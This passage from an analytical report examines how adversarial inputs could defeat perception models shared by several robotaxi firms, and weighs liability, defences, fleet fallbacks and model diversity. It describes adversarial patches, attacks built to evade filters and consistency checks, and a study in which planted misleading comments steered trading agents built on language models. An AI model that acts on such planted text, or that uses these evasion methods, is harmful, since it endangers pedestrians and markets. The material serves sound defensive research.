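The Financial Stability Board reports that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets are especially hard to monitor, partly because data are scarce. Britain has had legal powers over critical suppliers since 2023, but in April 2026 the head of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that they were "sitting unused". Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that a minister expected the first designation decisions later that year. Meanwhile, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial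 system* (2026) reported that the Bank of England was running scenarios and simulations.

### Recalls, liability and supplier contracts

A reasonable objection is that existing law already addresses failures that affect several companies. Authorities can recall a defective part from every manufacturer's cars, injured people can sue, and an operator can require its supplier to agree to cover the operator's losses. The supplier then faces claims from all its customers, which should give it a strong reason to test the module thoroughly.

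Recalls provide the best support for this view. When several manufacturers' vehicles contain the same defective part, US rules require both the part's maker and each vehicle manufacturer to report it. The recall of Takata's airbag inflators covered about 67 million of them in the United States, and the regulator coordinated the repairs across manufacturers. Authorities can therefore address a shared defect across firms once it is known.

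A coordinated recall can take years to begin. Honda started recalling cars with Takata inflators in 2008, but US regulators didn't order a coordinated programme until 2015. Software repairs can reach vehicles much faster, but engineers first need a repair that works, and results from Go programs suggest that retraining may stop only the known attack. A regulator would also have to decide that a weakness to altered signs is a safety defect, which seems easier if cars crash than if they stop and wait.

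Product liability law is getting stronger. The EU's new directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when both an attacker and a defect caused the harm. In China, guidance issued by the Supreme People's Court in September 2026 preserves claims against manufacturers for defective automated vehicles. Courts may also order firms to hand over driving records when needed to establish the cause. If an adversarial input makes five firms' cars hit pedestrians, the victims therefore have a good legal claim to compensation, provided they can prove the defect.

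The law offers much weaker compensation for the losses that grow when fleets fail together. Under the EU directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a shift missed because robotaxis blocked a bridge. US courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Much of the $200 million in the two-firm example would probably be purely financial.

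Supplier contracts have a different weakness, which is that the supplier may be unable to pay all its customers at once. Suppose a supplier with $100 million in assets and insurance promises each of six customers up to $50 million if its module fails. Any one customer that checks the supplier's accounts will conclude that the promise is sound. But if the module fails for all six, they can claim $300 million, and the supplier can pay only a third of it. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017, leaving carmakers to pay much of the cost of replacing its inflators.

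A firm may also have no supplier from which to recover its losses. If two firms build their own modules from a free public encoder and one adversarial sign defeats both modules, each firm can be liable for its own vehicles, but the encoder's developers will usually have promised neither firm anything.

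## Choosing defences and planning recovery

Operators also need defences that work before and during an attack, because insurance claims and lawsuits help only afterwards. A firm can take five steps, which take effect in this order: harden the model, cross-check its output, limit what vehicles do when the model's confidence is low, detect the attack across the fleet, and repair the model and resume service. No published defence is reliable enough to let a firm skip the later steps.

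### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and corrects it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max over d of L( model(x + d), y ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x a training picture, y its correct label, d any change of the allowed size, and L the loss. The inner step searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed picture. With ten attack steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as many passes through the network, but the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

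The linear score shows why accuracy on clean pictures tends to fall. Adversarial training amounts to ordinary training after subtracting the attacker's largest possible movement, e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), from the score of every stop sign. The model can reduce this penalty only by shrinking its weights, including those on faint patterns that help it classify ordinary pictures. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites Ilyas and colleagues for a similar explanation in deep networks. Developers can adjust the balance between clean accuracy and resistance to attack. In TRADES, a variant that *SORA* (2026) describes, they set how heavily training penalises a model for answering differently on clean and altered pictures.

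*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones to measure how much the training reduces accuracy on clean pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the 30 adversarially trained models correctly labelled an average of 73.1% of clean pictures and 46.7% of attacked ones. Ordinary models of the same design scored about 8.5 percentage points higher on clean pictures. The reduction varies, and at least one adversarially trained model slightly beat its ordinary counterpart.

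The loss of accuracy on clean pictures can be much higher for a road-object detector. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) applied a related hardening method to such a detector. Its average precision rose from 0.18 to 6.2 under attack but fell from 30.2 to 19.8 on clean pictures. They think better tuning would help. As it stands, a firm using this detector would accept many more ordinary misses, and the detector would still mostly fail under attack.

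Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Measured robustness applies to the type and size of change that the tester tried, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this robustness does not carry over to other types. A model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a bright sticker on it.

### Certified protection against a small patch

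A certified defence proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a given picture, whatever the patch looks like. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that such a proof also covers attacks not yet invented.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested a method called PatchCleanser on German traffic signs. It uses 36 overlapping blank squares, or masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it. The method works like this:

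1. The classifier labels the picture 36 times, each time with one mask in place. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer.
2. If some labels differ from the majority, the method tests each of those masks by adding every other mask in turn. It accepts a minority label only if that label never changes.
3. If no minority label passes, the majority label is the answer.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. When it does, the mask that completely hides an attacker's patch gives the correct label, whatever a second mask covers. A wrong minority label fails the second step, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority and passes the second step. The method therefore returns the correct label whether the majority is right or wrong.

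With an ordinary classifier, PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures, because a mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits. When Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on masked signs, the share rose to 60.0%. But accuracy on clean signs fell to 93.7% with the new training and the defence, from 99.2% for the ordinary classifier alone. Against actual patches, the defended classifier was right 85.7% of the time and the ordinary one 76.6%. The attacker in that test had not targeted the defence, however, so 60.0% is the safer figure to rely on.

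The delay depends on the picture. If one run of the classifier takes a millisecond, 36 runs take 36 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels half a metre in that time. A disputed picture can need up to 666 runs, during which the car would travel about 9 metres.

The guarantee covers only a single square patch that takes up 2.4% of the picture, about 12 centimetres wide if the picture spans 75 centimetres. It doesn't cover two stickers or a camouflage over a whole car, like the one Lyu and colleagues tested. It also applies only once a detector has found the sign, so it doesn't protect against a hiding attack. *CertMask* (2025) certifies with less computation but leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

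A certificate also describes clean test pictures with known labels, which a car on the road doesn't have. *MRCert* (2026) therefore also measures how often a picture that already contains a patch gets a provable verdict. Certified detection, the subject of *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), is another option. It warns of a patch instead of correcting the label, so the vehicle needs a safe response to the warning.

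### Filtering the picture

An input filter looks for a suspicious region and blanks or smooths it before the picture reaches the model. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine filters and two certified defences on pictures of people with patches. Without a defence, average precision across 11 detectors was 30.7%. A filter called NutNet raised it to 76.5% and took about 70 milliseconds per picture, in which time a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about a metre. On one detector with a single patch, the better certified defence scored 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet.

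Filters do not guarantee protection. In the benchmark, PAD was the filter that best withstood attackers who knew about it, but it needed about 30 seconds per picture, far too slow for a moving car. With printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches, a dangerous error in a system meant to protect pedestrians.

New adversarial patterns can also get past a filter that has performed well. NAPGuard scored 75.9% in the benchmark, close to NutNet's score, but *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that NAPGuard flagged only one of 525 real-world pictures containing the paper's new pattern.

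### Checking one account of the scene against another

A consistency check compares two sources that should agree. *AD²* describes a detector that learns what normally stays the same across overlapping cameras and successive images. A map or radar can also be the second source, though a map can't confirm a temporary sign at roadworks.

Disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is correct. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier ones and comparing each sensor with the prediction. This could identify a sensor that suddenly goes wrong, but a slow attack would probably shift the prediction too.

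Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of two models on the same camera picture. One model draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the results match. For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on clean pictures and 0.10 when the attacker targeted the box-drawing model. With the best pairs, a randomly chosen attacked picture scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9% of the time. When the attacker also tried to make both models wrong in the same way, the average score rose to 0.52 and that share fell from 99.9% to about 95%. The check handled 20 pictures a second.

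These results are good against a strong attacker, who had access to both models and could alter every pixel. But a camera that takes 10 pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. Even if only one clean picture in a thousand triggered an alarm, each car would have 36 false alarms an hour, so a single alarm should not stop the vehicle.

Subtle attacks can evade a check. PercepGuard tests whether an object's movement fits its label. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), it flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which the attack shifted objects slightly. According to *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), it also can't detect a replayed lidar scan whose objects move plausibly. An assessor should ask which attacks each check can't detect, and whether another check can.

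### Giving the defence to an attacker who knows it

A defence can score well because the attack in the test was not designed for it. One defence, called "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines a classifier's internal results at several noisy resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the noise and the way of combining results hid the gradient that an attacker follows, so attacks failed even though the model was still easy to fool. When they adapted their attack to the defence, the defended model's accuracy on attacked pictures fell from 62% to 11% on one standard dataset and from 48% to 14% on another.

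Past results suggest that informed attackers usually get past defences against adversarial inputs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* summarises three reviews in which such attackers beat ten detection methods, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and all thirteen defences in a later group.

The test can be wrong too. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained a bug that made the changes ten times larger than the rules allowed, and they later withdrew the incorrect results. A weak attack causes the opposite error by making a defence look better than it is. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tested a defence for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Accuracy under attack fell from 39.6% to 27.2% when the attacker gave a little weight to avoiding the defence's detector, but only to 34.7% when the attacker gave it ten times as much weight. Testing only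 the second setting would have overrated the defence by 7.5 points. Even 27.2% is far above the 0.3% without the defence, so an informed test can also show that an imperfect defence is worth having.

Two firms with different patch detectors could still miss the same patch. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a patch designed to avoid one detector. The patch also reduced the performance of two others to well below what their developers had reported against informed attackers, although avoiding detection made it less harmful. A tester should therefore try each informed attack on every firm's defence, as in a transfer matrix.

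### When a thousand cars stop at once

Stopping is usually safe when one car's software is uncertain, but a thousand cars stopping together can block a city. The Stanford CIS article on the San Francisco blackout suggests that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as independent.

An operator can't sensibly prevent a car from stopping when its software is uncertain. But the operator can limit beforehand how many cars are in an area, so that most could leave the traffic lanes if they all had to stop. Suppose a district has 300 free kerb spaces and three operators have 300, 120 and 80 cars there. Any one fleet could park if it stopped alone, but if all 500 cars stopped, 200 would be left in traffic lanes. The limit therefore has to apply to the operators' combined fleets, and it costs them fares at busy times.

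Operators also need to choose fleet-wide commands carefully, because telling every car to stop immediately could cause the jam that the attacker wanted. Telling cars to finish their trips and then park spreads the stops over time. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in phases to avoid adding to congestion, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

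Cars also need to be able to reach a safe place without a network link. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Most pulled over, but in 63 reported cases cars stopped in intersections. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a link but that regulators had required one. A link is still useful because police and passengers may need to reach somebody. One compromise would be to require a link to start a trip, and also proof that the car can end the trip safely without one.

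Remote staff set another limit. When there is a constant queue,

cars moving = staff × minutes each car drives between requests / minutes per request

Suppose 12 workers serve 1,000 cars and each request takes one minute. If each car asks for help every two hours, the workers have plenty of spare time. If a citywide attack makes each car ask every ten minutes, only about 120 cars can be moving at any moment, and the other 880 stand still. The operator would need about 90 workers to prevent a queue. Letting the cars handle the most common request themselves would usually be cheaper than adding workers, provided it is safe.

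By the same arithmetic, 70 workers could keep 2,500 cars going only if each car requested help at most about once every 35 minutes. World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次* reports that Waymo has put incident managers on standby during major events since the blackout.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Each operator would need its own backup to avoid one shared queue. Texas will require fleets to have emergency response plans, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports. A joint exercise would show whether the operators' plans rely on the same tow trucks and staff.

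### Recognising an attack across the fleet

One unexplained stop is weak evidence of an adversarial sign, but several at the same place are much stronger evidence. Suppose a clean location triggers a false alarm in 1% of passing cars, and an adversarial sign triggers one in 60%. If the fleet reports a location when at least three of five successive cars raise an alarm, the chance that any five cars produce a report is about 1 in 100,000 at a clean location and 68% at the adversarial sign.

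The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, but an unusual, harmless mural might trigger one in every car that passes it. Someone should therefore look at the pictures from the cars before sending a crew or changing the software.

Sharing alarms between firms saves time. If each of three operators sends ten cars an hour past the sign, one operator alone needs half an hour to collect five passes, while the three together need ten minutes. The firms would have to agree in advance on what counts as an alarm and how to describe a location.

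### One repair for several firms

A shared module needs only one repair, which can protect every firm that uses the module, but a faulty repair also reaches all of them. If each repair has a 3% chance of being faulty, six firms with separate modules have a 17% chance that at least one of them receives a faulty repair, but almost no chance that all six do. If the six firms share one module, the chance that all of them receive a faulty repair is 3%.

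The following cross-firm procedure tries to keep the benefit and limit the danger:

1. Report. The operator sends its recordings, the software version and, if possible, the object itself to the supplier and to a neutral coordinator, such as a regulator.
2. Notify in confidence. The coordinator uses the inventory of shared components to contact every user of the affected version. The notice describes the symptom and a temporary measure, such as avoiding a road, without including a printable pattern or one operator's trade secrets.
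3. Set a date for public notice. Publishing early could attract copiers, but long secrecy leaves out firms that downloaded a free encoder and appear on no list. If the pattern is already circulating, secrecy has little value.
4. Test the repair. The tester uses the original object and new ones from an informed attacker, because the Go programs often resisted old attacks and lost to new ones.
5. Update in stages. The supplier starts with a few vehicles from every firm, since the same model may behave differently with another camera.
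6. Prepare a rollback. Each vehicle keeps the previous version and can return to it without a network link or a technician. After the CrowdStrike failure, withdrawing the update did not restart computers that had already crashed.

The first stage of a rollout has to be large enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a faulty repair makes each vehicle stall once every 100 days on average. If the supplier tests the repair for two days in 60 of the 6,000 vehicles that run the module, it should expect 1.2 stalls, but there is a 30% chance of seeing none. With 300 vehicles, it should expect six, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.25%.

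Updating only 300 vehicles first leaves the other 5,700 with the old weakness. If 1% of those encounter the adversarial input each day, that is 57 vehicles a day. Updating all 6,000 at once with a faulty repair would cause 60 stalls a day. If the input only makes cars stop, the two risks are similar and waiting seems sensible. If it makes them hit pedestrians, the operators should withdraw the unrepaired vehicles or keep them away from places where the input might appear. A rollback needs the same restrictions because it restores the weakness.

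Operators and regulators should agree on the criteria for resuming service before an incident, when nobody is losing money every day. Reasonable criteria would be:

- No failures in 300 independent closed-loop runs with new adversarial objects.
- No meaningful rise in misses or false stops in ordinary driving.
- Enough remote staff and tow trucks for the number of vehicles returning.
- A limit on how many vehicles all the firms together return each day.

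Service can also resume on one type of road at a time. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A regulator could apply a similar restriction to every firm that uses a defective module, and lift it for each firm once its own vehicles pass the tests.

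| Defence | Condition for correlated failure that it can break | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The input works on all the models | A type of attack that training did not include |
| Certified patch protection | The input works on all the models | Several patches, larger patches or a hidden sign |
| Input filter | The input works on all the models | A new pattern that several filters miss |
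| Consistency checks over time, maps and sensors | The error changes what the systems do | Slow attacks, or a false entry in a shared map |
| Fallback without a network link | The error changes what the systems do, because cars can clear the lane | Too few places to pull over |
| Enough remote staff | No fix arrives in time | One contractor serving several fleets |
| Joint limit on vehicles in an area | Many systems meet the input | Copies of the input in other areas |
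| Shared alarms and removal of the object | Many systems meet the input; no fix arrives in time | A moving object, or one that nobody recognises |
| Confidential notice and staged repair | No fix arrives in time | A faulty repair, or users who appear on no list |
| Rollback | No fix arrives in time, if the fix itself is faulty | The original weakness returns |
| Test by an informed attacker | None directly; it shows whether the other defences work | A test with too little effort or a bug |

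## Deciding whether firms should use different models

No published defence rules out an input that defeats a model used by several firms. If each firm used a different model, one input might stop only one fleet. But some firms would have to give up the best model available, testers would have to divide their effort, and one input might still defeat several models.

### The case for diversity

In September 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Windows ran on more than 90% of desktop computers, so a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) could use a single flaw to reach nearly all of them. Geer and his co-authors suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry.

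The argument that diversity protects computers against worms applies only partly to road signs. Diversity slows a worm because each infected computer can infect fewer others. An altered sign doesn't spread from car to car, so diversity can only reduce the number of passing cars it fools.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with a more accurate algorithm, which gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

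Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm, and every ranking of them is either correct or exactly reversed. A firm's own ranking is correct 80% of the time, independently of the other firm's, and the algorithm's is correct 90% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
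|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 5.14 | 4.77 |
| The algorithm | 5.77 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each averages 5.00, less than the 5.14 each would average if both used their own judgement. This is because both firms miss the best candidate when the shared list is reversed, which happens 10% of the time. With separate judgements, both miss that candidate only 4% of the time.

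Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, at least one better algorithm creates this trap, but not all do. In the example, an algorithm that was right more than about 93% of the time would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

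The theorem doesn't apply directly to vehicles, because two firms can't hire the same person but their cars can both recognise the same stop sign. But the incentive is similar, and as with perception modules X and Y, each firm can choose sensibly for itself and still contribute to a worse result for everyone.

### A reply from one of the same researchers

Manish Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three kinds of objection, mostly using hiring as the example.

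They reject the best-known objection, that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of every job. If two firms have one job each and three people apply, one person stays jobless whether or not the firms share a list. When every order of candidates is equally likely, each person misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared lists and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate lists, which is a third in both cases.

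This reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that other cases differ, and give the example of film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would leave more actors without a prize. An altered sign is much more like the film awards than the job market, because the number of vehicle failures isn't fixed, and one firm's car misreading the sign doesn't prevent another's from misreading it too.

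They consider the second objection, about people's control over their own chances, inconclusive. One version is that a single algorithm is easier to game. They answer that people can also game one firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and that averaging several algorithms makes gaming less worthwhile. But the benefit of averaging assumes that a trick that raises one score leaves the others unchanged, which isn't true of an adversarial input that transfers between models.

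Hedden and Raghavan find the third objection, that monoculture wastes information, more persuasive. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms sharing one estimate of the same quality. Firms sharing an average of all the separate estimates did slightly better still, so they argue that a monoculture could combine many algorithms into one. They doubt that this is always practical, since somebody has to build all the algorithms first. The simulations also assume that the estimates' errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible.

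The argument they find perhaps most compelling is that users of one algorithm may stop exploring. If it wrongly rejects a good option early on, nobody tries that option again. They prove that separate groups identify the better of two options more often over a long enough period, though they note that many platforms already experiment deliberately. The case of vehicles is loosely similar. If two firms' cars read the same sign differently, the disagreement can alert an investigator, but cars with identical models will all make the same mistake and may give no such warning.

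One of their points in favour of monoculture, that faults are easier to trace and correct in a single algorithm, does apply to vehicles. But they don't consider an attacker, and they leave settings unlike hiring, such as medicine, to later work. Their paper is a good reason not to condemn every shared algorithm, but it gives little reassurance about one that attackers are trying to defeat.

### Separately written programs

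The value of diversity depends on whether different systems fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of this in 1986. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

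The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 130 expected if failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together. Programmers who had worked separately made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Diversity still helped. Judging by the counts of joint failures, a majority vote among three versions would have failed about 19 times less often than an average single version. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three versions but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

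The experiment used students, one small program and random inputs. The random inputs matter most here, because an attacker would deliberately look for one of the 1,255 inputs. Even a small overlap between two models' weaknesses can be enough to make both fail if an attacker finds it.

### Shared components and correlated errors in language models

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether models that share components fail the same people. It compared how often every model failed the same person with how often they would if their failures were independent. Sharing training data reliably increased the overlap in failures on standard tests of algorithmic fairness. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to their own tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how it was adapted. This fits the finding that adversarial images sometimes fail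 to transfer between products with the same visual encoder.

The largest body of data comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (13% by chance) and 60% on Helm (33% by chance).

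More accurate models tended to share more of their wrong answers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the other leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 6.6, and a shared architecture added 7.6. The choice of supplier therefore mattered, but how much depended on the data.

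These figures overstate the problem in one respect. Some exam questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, so good models that agree on the right answer are counted as making the same error. But the measure is too narrow for vehicles, because two cars can fail together by making different mistakes.

The comparison can also help find shared components that an inventory missed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the models are related. If two suppliers' perception models shared errors this often, an assessor should ask whether both models were derived from the same earlier model.

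Smaller studies report similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean the models reasoned badly in the same way.

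*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote could correct such errors. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weak models in the vote probably explain part of the result, so a vote among a few equally good models could still be useful. But the result suggests that a developer who adds models to a vote should test the vote itself.

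### Trading agents given false information

None of these models was under attack. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the September 2026 study of trading agents, comes closer to testing an attack because it gave the agents misleading information.

The researchers first gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, five times each. They separated each model's trades into a part that pushed the price towards its true value and a remainder, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. In this comparison, capability predicted shared errors better than a common provider did.

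Averaging over more agents reduces only the part of the remainder that they don't share, as with correlated insurance claims. The study estimated the variance of a single model's remainder at 0.021, of which 0.010 would persist however many agents took part. The variance would therefore be about 0.016 for the average of two agents and 0.011 for the average of eight.

The researchers then ran a simulated market for a single asset. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. They gradually replaced random traders with language model agents, using one model family at a time. When the information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of language model agents grew.

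In the misleading condition, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. The tracking error (the distance between the price and the true value) grew with the language models' share of the market. With only language models trading, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders, and the share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction was 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet. With neutral comments, that share was 100% for all three.

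The study concludes that adding providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failure. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that false information harms each model family. The attacked markets never mixed providers, and the researchers ran each condition only three times, so the conclusion about providers rests on the first experiment. The study lists two models from each of four companies, so only about three of the 21 pairs in that experiment can have shared a provider. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

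For vehicles, the result is most relevant when several firms use language-based planners that read the same words, such as those on a sign or in a road-closure notice. Choosing a capable planner from another supplier may give little protection in that case, as the disguised notes in the fruit-sorting study also suggest. The result is much less relevant to printed patterns that exploit details of one detector, so the assessor should estimate the overlap separately for written commands and for computed patterns.

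### Changing the rules instead of the model

Different models can respond to the same event in different ways or at different times. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested this idea in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage 5% of the shares on behalf of clients. In the initial setup, about 80% of the agents use the same provider's model. Automatic rules reduce a client's holdings when prices become volatile or losses grow too large.

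The main measure is how far the agents' own trades push the market down over the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable effect (±5%) |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| Daily limit on the agents' trades after heavy trading | 35% smaller |
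| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Using more providers didn't help because the agents' opinions mostly led them to move money from one share to another. The market-wide falls came from rules that made many agents sell at once.

Using different models helped when false information reached only one provider's model. A false report to the dominant provider pushed the market down by 1.05%, but the same report to one of ten equal providers pushed it down by only 0.19%. When the report reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Different models can therefore limit the damage from a weakness in one model, but not from false information that misleads them all.

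The agents in this simulation follow rules that Kohli wrote and are not language models. The finding that rules matter more than opinions depends partly on the rules Kohli gave the agents, and nobody has yet compared it with data from real agents on this scale.

The closest equivalent in traffic is a shared stopping rule. Firms can't sensibly vary whether a car stops for a pedestrian, but they can vary what it does after an uncertain stop, such as how long it waits, where it pulls over and when it asks for help. These differences could reduce the number of cars stuck at once, even if the same sign stopped them all.

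### Training models to make different mistakes

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. They trace shared errors to the training data and the random choices made during training.

If a developer trains each model on an independent sample, the models' errors on an input chosen before training are independent. Three models that each have a 10% chance of being wrong on that input then have a 0.1% chance of all being wrong.

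Training several models on the same sample with different random choices is cheaper but helps only in some cases. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit for learning methods that are "pointwise replicable". This means that, if the random choices stay fixed, training on a new sample rarely changes the answer for a given input. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong on the input and ρ the chance that two such samples lead to different answers. For most samples,

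chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7%. This is lower than the 10% for one model but far above the 0.1% for independent samples. In this case, the formula holds for at least 90% of training samples. Such replicability can also require much more data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate samples when the number of models is small.

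Extra models can't make up for missing data. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a rare type of sign. A random sample of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample may misread the sign. To bring the chance of missing the sign below 0.1%, the developer needs about 69,000 pictures.

These theorems cover yes-or-no classification without an attacker. Their guarantees apply to an input chosen before training, whereas an attacker can study the finished models and search for an input that defeats all of them. Separate samples of ordinary road pictures may also contain the same fragile patterns. A firm could reasonably use separate data to reduce accidental joint errors, but it would still have to attack the models together to learn whether they resist an adversarial input.

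### Comparing three arrangements

Suppose six firms can choose between two perception models, X and Y. Each year an attacker has a 2% chance of finding an input that defeats X and, independently, a 2% chance of finding one that defeats Y. An input made for one model has a 30% chance of also defeating the other. These figures are invented, and for simplicity they are the same for hiding and appearing attacks.

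| Arrangement | Hiding attack: any firm affected | Hiding attack: all six | Appearing attack: any firm affected | Appearing attack: all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six use X | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Three use X and three use Y | 4% | 1.2% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Every vehicle uses both, and either can stop it | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4% | 4% |
| Every vehicle uses both, and both must agree to stop | 4% | 4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

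Splitting the firms between the models makes it less likely that all six fail but more likely that some do. Putting both models in every vehicle involves the same trade-off as combining a camera with a lidar. If either model can stop the vehicle, pedestrians are safer, but a false stop becomes more likely and affects all six fleets. Responding less drastically when the models disagree, such as by slowing down while other sensors check the scene, could reduce this problem.

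The comparison changes if a supplier can test one model more thoroughly than two. Let p₁ be the yearly chance of defeating the model when all firms share it, p₂ the chance for each model when they use two, and t the chance that an input transfers. For small probabilities, splitting the firms makes a failure of all six less likely if

t < p₁ / (2 × p₂)

If p₁ and p₂ are equal, splitting is better only when the transfer rate t is below 50%. If concentrating the testing on one model halves p₁, t has to be below 25%. But if a shared model attracts enough additional attacks to make p₁ more than twice p₂, splitting is better at any transfer rate.

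An assessor can work through the decision as follows:

1. State which failure matters most. Two models in one vehicle may suit an operator that is mainly worried about missed pedestrians, while a city that fears blocked roads may prefer to divide the models between firms.
2. Compare the models in ordinary driving. If the second model causes many more crashes every year, its benefit in a rare attack may not justify them.
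3. Attack both models with the same new objects, including objects designed on both at once. Record every joint failure, even if the two models make different errors, and use the results to estimate t.
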